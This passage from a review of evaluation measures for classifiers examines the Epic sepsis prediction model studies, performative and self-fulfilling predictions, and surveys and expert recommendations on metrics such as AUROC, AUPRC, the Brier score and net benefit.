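| Did not receive antibiotics in time | 183 | about 684 | 21% |
| All | 843 | 1,709 | 33% |

The model was about half as likely to catch the patients whose treatment was late as those whose treatment was on time.

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, that each hospital needs to tune the threshold for its own staff, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also reduce sensitivity, which was already only 33%. It would not improve the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

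The argument about the 183 patients is stronger, because an alert system can be worth having despite a poor AUROC. With a precision of 12%, the alerts are better than none if missing a case is worse than about seven needless evaluations. But this counts every caught case as a benefit. If only the 183 patients could have benefited, the alerts are better than none only if missing a case is worse than about 36 needless evaluations. Hospitals might accept either figure, but AUROC doesn't account for how harmful a missed case is relative to a needless evaluation.

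### Why Epic's own figure was higher

Epic had used a different label. It counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which patients clinicians would recognise as having sepsis, and when. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

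A further Michigan study tested the model on 77,000 hospitalised adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.87 when the researchers included predictions from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A blood culture is a test for infection, so a doctor who orders one already suspects an infection. The researchers think the model was partly detecting this suspicion through the tests and treatments in the record. The X-ray network that recognised the hospital relied on a similar cue, but this one works in every hospital, so testing the model at a new hospital would not reveal the problem.

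### Version 2 at several hospitals

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses many decision trees instead of one regression formula, and developers train it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of both infection and organ dysfunction. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had retrained it. The table shows the results at the threshold at which the model caught 60% of cases in each system.

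| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Visits with sepsis | Precision per visit | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% | 21 |

The first version, running in the background on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new label may explain part of the improvement, but Epic changed the algorithm and training data too. The test also favours the version trained on Sepsis-3, because it used Sepsis-3 as its label.

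MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was less common at MetroHealth. Thresholds also varied widely, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could miss many more cases than it expected.

The 60% sensitivity leaves out some patients with sepsis. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded everyone who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases. At Michigan, where the share was highest, 60% of the remaining cases is only 42% of all sepsis cases.

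*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* shows how much a model's measured performance depends on the label. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 at Mass General Brigham in Boston without showing its scores to staff. They evaluated the same scores from 198,494 visits against three official definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
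|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The model scores highest on AUROC under SEP-1 and on AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) under Sepsis-3. Part of the difference in AUPRC comes from prevalence. Each definition also has a legitimate purpose, so the scores can't determine which one to use. Having doctors review each record by hand would produce better labels, but it would be impractical for 200,000 visits.

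The AUROC also depends on which patients are included. About two thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and fewer than 0.3% of these patients had sepsis. They are easy to rank below sicker patients. When only patients admitted from the emergency department were included, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than version 1. In the four health systems, the AUROC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues used predictions made before the first sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis. The Boston results are less clear. Using only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics made little difference, but using only those made before the first lactate test, which doctors order when they suspect sepsis, lowered the AUROC under Sepsis-3 from 0.89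 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues write that they found no significant deterioration before clinical recognition, which doesn't fit this drop.

### One score per stay or one per alert

A prediction model may score a hospital patient hundreds of times, and most studies reduce those scores to one per stay. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with evaluating each prediction separately. Their preprint covers 31,951 stays in the Tufts hospitals near Boston, 3.3% of them with sepsis. The hospitals ran version 2 of the sepsis model without retraining it or showing its scores to clinicians.

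In the analysis by stay, a patient with sepsis counted as caught if their highest score in the eight hours before onset reached the threshold of 25. For patients without sepsis, the researchers used the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86 and the precision 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. In the analysis by prediction, they tested each hour's score as a prediction of whether the patient would develop sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the precision to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

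The analysis by stay does not count false alerts raised more than eight hours before onset in patients who developed sepsis. It also makes the model look better because patients without sepsis had short stays (a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm. A nurse has to respond to each alert without knowing which patients will develop sepsis, so the figure of 24 is closer to the nurse's experience.

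The fall in AUROC is harder to interpret. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, with a 12-hour horizon, and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85. Their model had been retrained locally, which may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them. This removes easy comparisons between new arrivals, who account for most sepsis cases, and patients who have been in hospital for days.

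Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after one sounds. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They suggest that early alerts for patients who later developed sepsis had muted the alerts closer to onset. But an early alert may still have led a nurse to watch the patient more closely, a benefit the analysis can't measure.

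### Predictions that change the outcome

The formula for expected error assumes a fixed population. When people act on predictions, the population depends on the classifier. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this "performative prediction" in 2020. If D(f) is the population that results from using classifier f, the expected error becomes

R(f) = E over D(f) of ℓ(f(X), Y).

The classifier now affects both the predictions and the data used to judge them. Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining, so Perdomo and colleagues studied the effect of repeated retraining. They proved that it converges to a stable classifier if the population responds weakly enough to the predictions. A stable classifier is the best one for the data that its own use produces.

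For example, suppose patients have a 30% risk of dying if nurses pay them no special attention, and each percentage point of predicted risk draws enough attention to lower the actual risk by half a point. If the model predicts q, the actual risk is 0.30 − 0.5q. A model trained on past patients predicts 30%, and 15% die. After retraining, it predicts 15%, the nurses pay less attention, and 22.5% die. Further retraining converges on 20%, the only prediction that matches the resulting death rate. But fewer patients die when the model predicts 30%, so if the nurses can spare the time, the hospital should prefer that prediction, even though it is twice the actual death rate.

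Acting on a prediction makes it less true in this example, but can also make it more true. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows and treats only the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

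Some invented figures show what happens to the AUROC. Suppose there are 100 patients in each group and all of them used to receive treatment, with 70 survivors in the slow-growing group and 40 in the fast-growing group. The model gives the first group the higher score. Pairing each of the 110 survivors with each of the 90 patients who died makes 9,900 pairs. The survivor has the higher score in 70 × 60 = 4,200 of them, and the two are tied in 4,500. Counting ties as half,

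AUROC = (4,200 + 2,250)/9,900 = 0.65.

The hospital then stops treating the fast-growing group as futile, and its survivors fall from 40 to 20. There are now 90 survivors and 110 deaths, so

AUROC = (70 × 80 + 1,850)/9,900 = 0.75.

Twenty more patients have died, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. If the hospital had instead given the second group an extra treatment that raised its survivors to 60, the AUROC would have fallen to 0.55.

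Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment helps everyone and doctors reserve it for patients with good predicted outcomes, the AUROC never falls after deployment, whatever its value was before. Whether the change benefits patients depends on how doctors treated them previously.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Before the model | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody treated | Harm | Benefit |
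| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Nobody treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everybody treated | Harm | Benefit |

The table simplifies real hospitals by assuming that there are two kinds of patient, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that the previous policy was to treat everyone or no one. The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions in this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with poor prospects from overtreatment, which is sensible only if the treatment would do little for them.

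Checking calibration gives some warning, because the model in the example predicted 40% survival for the second group and only 20% survived. If a developer responded by retraining the model, it would predict 20%, which is perfectly calibrated and seems to confirm that treatment is futile. The new data include no treated patients from this group, so they don't show that 40% could have survived with treatment. The harmful policy is then stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense.

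Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the outcomes. They conclude that such a model is useless for decisions, but this goes too far. If radiotherapy had not affected survival in the second group, stopping it would have left the model calibrated and spared 100 people the side effects.

The sepsis model may affect its own labels through the doctors who see its alerts. A patient counts as having Sepsis-3 only if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts these orders for someone whose organs are failing for another reason can therefore turn a false positive into a true one. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but note that the rate of sepsis didn't change when version 2 replaced version 1. The rate could have stayed the same even if different patients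 received the label. The two Boston studies avoid the problem because no clinician saw the scores.

### When finding people is not the obstacle

Accurate predictions can also do little to change outcomes. Wisconsin's public schools use an early warning system that predicts which pupils will drop out, so that staff can help them. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) analysed nearly a decade of the system's data and found that it ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the analysis could not rule out that it had no effect.

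They argue that the schools could have directed help just as efficiently by choosing schools and districts instead of individual pupils, because dropping out depends so heavily on a pupil's surroundings. A simple calculation shows why better targeting may add little. The number of extra graduates is

pupils helped × share who would have dropped out × share of those whom the help keeps in school.

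Suppose a programme helps 1,000 pupils and keeps in school 5% of those who would otherwise drop out. If it selects pupils by school, and 30% of them would otherwise drop out, it gains 15 graduates. If selecting by individual scores raises that share to 40%, it gains 20. A better classifier can only raise this share, whereas doubling the effectiveness of the help would gain 30 graduates even if pupils were still selected by school.

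Similar limits may apply to sepsis alerts, since doctors at Michigan had already treated most of the patients version 1 caught. Scott and colleagues ran a randomised trial of septic shock alerts, described in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, in which hospital sites switched on the alerts in random order. The main treatment outcome was 39.0% in one group and 38.9% in the other, and the alerts had no material effect on shock or the time to antibiotics. The result alone doesn't show whether doctors already knew, ignored the alerts or lacked the means to act faster.

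Conversely, a model with a poor score can be useful. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that researchers at MetroHealth in Cleveland randomly assigned 598 emergency patients, showing the model's alerts for 285 and silencing them for 313. The trial came before version 2, so it must have used the model that did badly at Michigan. Patients with visible alerts received antibiotics sooner. Case Western Reserve University's *Early warning system for sepsis shown to improve survival rates* reports that they also spent more days alive and out of hospital. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, objected that other researchers had tested the sepsis score in isolation, when its role is to support a team.

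His objection is fair, but the trial tested the team as well as the score, because the alerts also went to pharmacists. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* credits people, process and technology together. A simpler alert might have worked as well with the same team. The hospital also stopped the trial early because the results were good, and trials stopped for this reason tend to overstate the benefit.

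### What observational evidence can show

A study that compares scores with recorded outcomes can show how well a model ranks patients, how many alerts it raises and how much its performance varies between hospitals. It can also disprove a general claim. Epic gave an AUROC range of 0.76 to 0.83, for example, but the AUROC at one hospital was 0.63. Such a study can't show whether the model helps patients, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Wong and colleagues say their four-system study was not designed to measure effects on mortality.

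Comparing death rates before and after deployment comes closer to measuring whether a system saves lives, but it can mislead. Dutta and colleagues describe a study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after an alert based on the Epic model was introduced. They warn that staff may have started to record milder cases. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 recorded cases and 200 deaths, a rate of 20%. If staff become more alert to sepsis and record another 500 mild cases, with 10 deaths, the rate falls to 14% even though no deaths have been prevented.

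An alert threshold sometimes provides a better comparison, because patients just above and just below it are almost equally ill, but only those above it trigger the alert. Gallo and colleagues used this design to study an alert that brought a nurse and a doctor together when a patient seemed to be deteriorating. At the threshold, the share of patients who needed an escalation in care was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. The estimate assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold, and it applies only to patients near it. Patients with much higher scores may gain less, because staff can see that they are ill without an alert.

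Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, but few exist. Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care*, a trial registration, states that hospitals widely use pop-up sepsis alerts but that nobody knows whether they improve care. The alerts it describes follow a simple checklist of symptoms and signs, so the benefit of even this older technology is uncertain.

The published cases are not a random sample of deployed systems either. Researchers can study a commercial model only if they have access to its scores and to patient records, which favours large academic hospitals. Singh became interested in the model while chairing a committee that oversaw machine learning at a hospital that already licensed it. Many hospitals adopt such tools without testing them locally, so failures there go unpublished. Journals and reporters are also more likely to cover a widely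 used product that performs badly than a small system that works as expected. Reports of success are also selective, because customers with disappointing results have less reason to report them than the customers cited by Epic's director of nursing, who reported a 20.6% fall in sepsis deaths.

Harmful self-fulfilling predictions are especially likely to be missing from the literature, because their AUROC gives nobody a reason to investigate. The cases above prove that a good score can accompany a bad result in practice, but counting them is a poor way to estimate how often this happens.

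## Surveys of which measures are used and recommended

Case studies like those of the sepsis models can't show how often researchers choose an unsuitable measure. Surveys cover far more papers, but they only record which measures researchers report, so someone still has to judge whether each choice suited its purpose. Several expert groups have published advice on choosing measures, and much of their disagreement comes from having different uses in mind.

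### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML on machine learning in general, FAccT on fairness and accountability, and CHIL on health. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, identified the papers with two-class classifiers and listed the measures in each. Accuracy was the most common measure in these papers at ICML (55.8%) and FAccT (61.3%), followed by AUROC. At CHIL, AUROC came first at 78.8% and accuracy second at 33.6%. AUPRC was more common at CHIL (27.7%) than at ICML (8.7%) or FAccT (2.9%). The Brier score stayed below 15% and log loss below 5%.

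An earlier meta-analysis by Jamain, which Hand and colleagues cite, found that about 97% of reported performance results were error rates. The error rate is one minus accuracy. Both this figure and the lower one from Flores and colleagues show that accuracy has long been popular, but the drop between them doesn't show how fast its popularity is falling, because Jamain counted results and Flores and colleagues counted papers. If a paper reports 100 accuracies and one AUROC, 99% of its results are accuracies, but a count of papers records one use of each measure.

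Researchers rarely check whether a medical model works equally well for different groups. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 23 prominent papers on predicting cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None reported a fairness measure, which compares a model's outputs or errors between groups such as men and women. In 92% of the cardiovascular papers with data on race or ethnicity, one racial or ethnic group made up more than half of the study population.

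### When a language model reads the papers

When a language model decides whether a paper reports a measure, its errors distort the figures for rare measures most. Suppose it detects a measure in 95% of the papers that use it, but also wrongly detects it in 5% of the papers that don't. If 56% of papers use accuracy and 2% use log loss, the survey's figures will be about 55% and 7%. The finding that accuracy is the most used measure at ICML and FAccT is therefore fairly safe, but the figures for the Brier score and log loss are rough.

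These two figures have another problem. Flores and colleagues told the model to look for the Brier score and log loss, but the list of names it could use in its final summary included neither. The nearest options were mean squared error and cross-entropy. Papers also use mean squared error to judge numerical predictions, and cross-entropy is the usual training loss, so the survey may have counted papers that never evaluated probabilities. It may also have missed Brier scores because the model had no name to record them under.

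The researchers checked only a handful of papers by hand. Even finding no mistakes in ten papers would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, confirmed the main pattern, but it reread only the papers that Haiku had selected, so it couldn't find any that Haiku had missed. The researchers could have estimated the errors and corrected for them if people had labelled a few hundred randomly chosen papers.

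McDermott and colleagues used language models to find papers claiming that AUPRC is better than AUROC when positives are rare. A keyword search of over 1.5 million preprints found 8,244 that mentioned both measures. GPT-3.5 reduced these to 2,728, and GPT-4 Turbo to 201. After adding papers from other searches and reviewing the claims by hand, the researchers had 424 papers. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most common source, cited 144 times, argues that the precision-recall curve may be more informative than the ROC curve, but not that the area under it is a better measure.

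Most of the 424 papers probably do make the claim, since they were reviewed manually, but the review doesn't show how many others the search missed. The automated search found only 203 candidates, including two from a separate set of conference papers, so more than half of the final list came from elsewhere. The total is best treated as a minimum, and dividing it by 1.5 million would not give a meaningful rate.

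The paper's appendix differs slightly from its main text. The list described as papers without a citation has 257 entries, so it is presumably the list of papers with a citation. The list of papers citing only irrelevant sources has 114 entries, not 135. The conclusion holds either way, because 66% to 71% of the papers give no source that supports the claim.

### Does the habit do harm?

Reporting accuracy does no harm if a more suitable measure would have led to the same choice of classifier, but neither survey tested whether it would have. A study could test this by rescoring published predictions with a measure suited to each application and counting how often the preferred classifier changes.

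Hand and colleagues only conjecture that many comparisons of classifiers are irrelevant to the problems they are supposed to address. They illustrate the danger clearly with a story by Dyrland and colleagues, in which a factory manager tries two classifiers and earns more money with the one that scores worse on "widely used" measures. The story isn't evidence of how often this happens.

Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025) say in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* that most new medical AI methods never reach clinical practice, largely because of poor validation. Poor validation could well contribute, but so could cost, regulation and hospitals' computer systems, and a survey of published measures can't separate these causes.

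### Thirty-two measures, two tests

Van Calster and colleagues give the most detailed advice for medicine. They applied two tests to 32 measures. A measure passes the first if it is at least semi-proper, and the second if it either describes only statistical performance or accounts properly for error costs. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), reports that 17 measures pass both tests, 14 pass one and F1 passes neither. The table gives the breakdown from the preprint.

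| What the measures assess | Number | Pass both tests | Fail at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3 | AUROC | AUPRC and partial AUROC fail the second |
| Calibration | 6 | All | None |
| Overall quality of probabilities | 9 | 7, including the Brier score and log loss | Mean absolute error and discrimination slope fail the first |
| Classification at a threshold | 11 | None | 10 fail the first, F1 fails both |
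| Clinical utility | 3 | All | None |

The discrimination slope is the average predicted probability among positives minus the average among negatives.

Some of the ratings are questionable. Van Calster and colleagues call expected calibration error strictly proper, but a model can be perfectly calibrated by predicting the prevalence for everyone. The measure is therefore semi-proper at best, which would still pass. They also call F1 semi-proper when the threshold equals the prevalence, but the best threshold for F1 is half the highest attainable F1, which need not equal the prevalence.

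The second test also requires judgement. AUPRC and F1 fail it partly because they leave out true negatives, but sensitivity passes even though it leaves them out too. Accuracy also passes, although ranking classifiers by accuracy amounts to assuming equal error costs. Van Calster and colleagues seem to fail a measure when they think it is meant to go beyond statistical description but doesn't state the costs. Other statisticians could judge the same measures differently.

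They recommend that every study report four things:

- AUROC, because poor discrimination suggests that the model needs better predictors.
- A calibration plot.
- A measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve.
- A plot of the predicted probabilities, drawn separately for patients with and without the disease.

In the ovarian tumour example, the last plot shows that most benign tumours had very low predicted probabilities, while the cancers' probabilities were more spread out. The AUROC of 0.91 does not show this difference.

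The advice is that calibration matters most when researchers test a model in a new population, and that the calibration slope may be enough when they test it on the population it was developed for. Van Calster and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for most measures, but not for clinical utility, where statisticians disagree about using them. Those who object argue that a doctor has to choose some treatment even when the evidence is uncertain, and so should choose the one with the highest expected benefit.

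### Checklists, decision trees and a dictionary

Hand and colleagues provide a checklist showing which of six properties each of 26 measures has, such as treating both classes alike or using all four counts in the confusion matrix. They don't recommend particular measures. A user first decides which properties the application needs, so lacking one may be an advantage. Only two of the measures, the weighted error rate and Fβ, let the user set the relative importance of errors. The checklist covers only measures calculated at a fixed threshold, so it excludes AUROC and the Brier score.

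Metrics Reloaded, a framework published in 2024 by Lena Maier-Hein, Annika Reinke and colleagues, uses decision trees to help image analysis researchers choose suitable measures. Many of the same researchers contributed to *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, a catalogue of common mistakes compiled through a Delphi process, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and revise their views in light of the group's answers. This is a good way to collect known problems from many specialities, but agreement among experts doesn't show that following their advice leads to better models.

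In *Metrics for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Gonzales, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) present a machine-readable taxonomy of 207 measures. It is part of ROADMAP, a standard vocabulary for describing AI in radiology. Each entry gives a definition and, for some measures, alternative names, formulas and limits. Each measure is also linked to what it assesses, such as calibration or fairness. The taxonomy could help a hospital recognise that one supplier's "recall" is another's "sensitivity", but inclusion in it is not a recommendation.

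*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 fairness measures in 42 publications. Some compare only the model's outputs across groups, such as the share of each group that it calls positive. These measures don't need labels, which is useful if past inequality has distorted the labels. However, if a disease affects 20% of one group and 10% of another, a perfect classifier will call different shares of the two groups positive, and so will appear unfair by this measure.

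Most of the 63 measures instead compare performance against the labels, so any faults in the labels affect them too. The algorithm that predicted health costs would have passed such a comparison, because its predictions matched later costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Matos and colleagues identified only one measure that compares clinical utility between groups, so researchers have hardly any way to show whether a model leads to worse decisions for one group.

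### Where the recommendations conflict

Much of the conflicting advice answers different questions.

| Purpose | Recommended measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Report how well a medical prediction model works | AUROC, calibration plot, net benefit, plot of probabilities | Van Calster and colleagues |
| Choose a model for separate decisions with an uncertain threshold | Brier score or log loss, preferably over plausible thresholds only | Flores and colleagues |
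| Choose a model when the number of places is uncertain | AUROC | Flores and colleagues |
| Fill a known number of places | Precision or recall among the highest-scoring cases | Flores and colleagues |
| Compare methods with no application in mind | AUROC | McDermott and colleagues |
| Find a few promising candidates, with no groups to treat fairly | AUPRC | McDermott and colleagues |
| Compare classifiers at fixed thresholds | Any measure whose properties match the aims | Hand and colleagues |

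Flores and colleagues make the Brier score central to their advice because they want a single number for choosing between models. Van Calster and colleagues, who want to describe one model, consider it inessential because it doesn't show whether the fault lies in discrimination or calibration. They agree that such scores are more useful for comparing models.

The two groups also differ on AUROC. Flores and colleagues reserve it for decisions with a quota and consider its popularity in health research a mismatch, because doctors usually decide about each patient separately. Van Calster and colleagues require it, but only as a description of discrimination, and say that no value of AUROC proves a model useful. The survey's figure of 78.8% doesn't show whether health researchers misuse the measure, because it counts papers that rely on AUROC alone together with papers that also report a calibration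 plot and net benefit.

Hand and colleagues think a measure that ignores true negatives suits some applications, while Van Calster and colleagues call ignoring them an important flaw. The two positions are compatible because Van Calster and colleagues are writing about decisions to treat patients, where sparing a healthy person an operation has value, and they leave aside tasks such as finding lesions on a scan.

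The dispute over partial AUROC is harder to resolve. Baker and colleagues suggested it for users who know their range of thresholds, but Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because a requirement such as "at least 90% sensitivity" can imply very different thresholds, depending on prevalence and specificity. Flores and colleagues also reject it for most applications, because the weight given to each cost ratio depends on the model's scores. Users who know their thresholds can instead calculate net benefit or a bounded Brier score over the same range, both of which make the error costs explicit. Partial AUROC makes more sense for a hospital with a limited number of beds.
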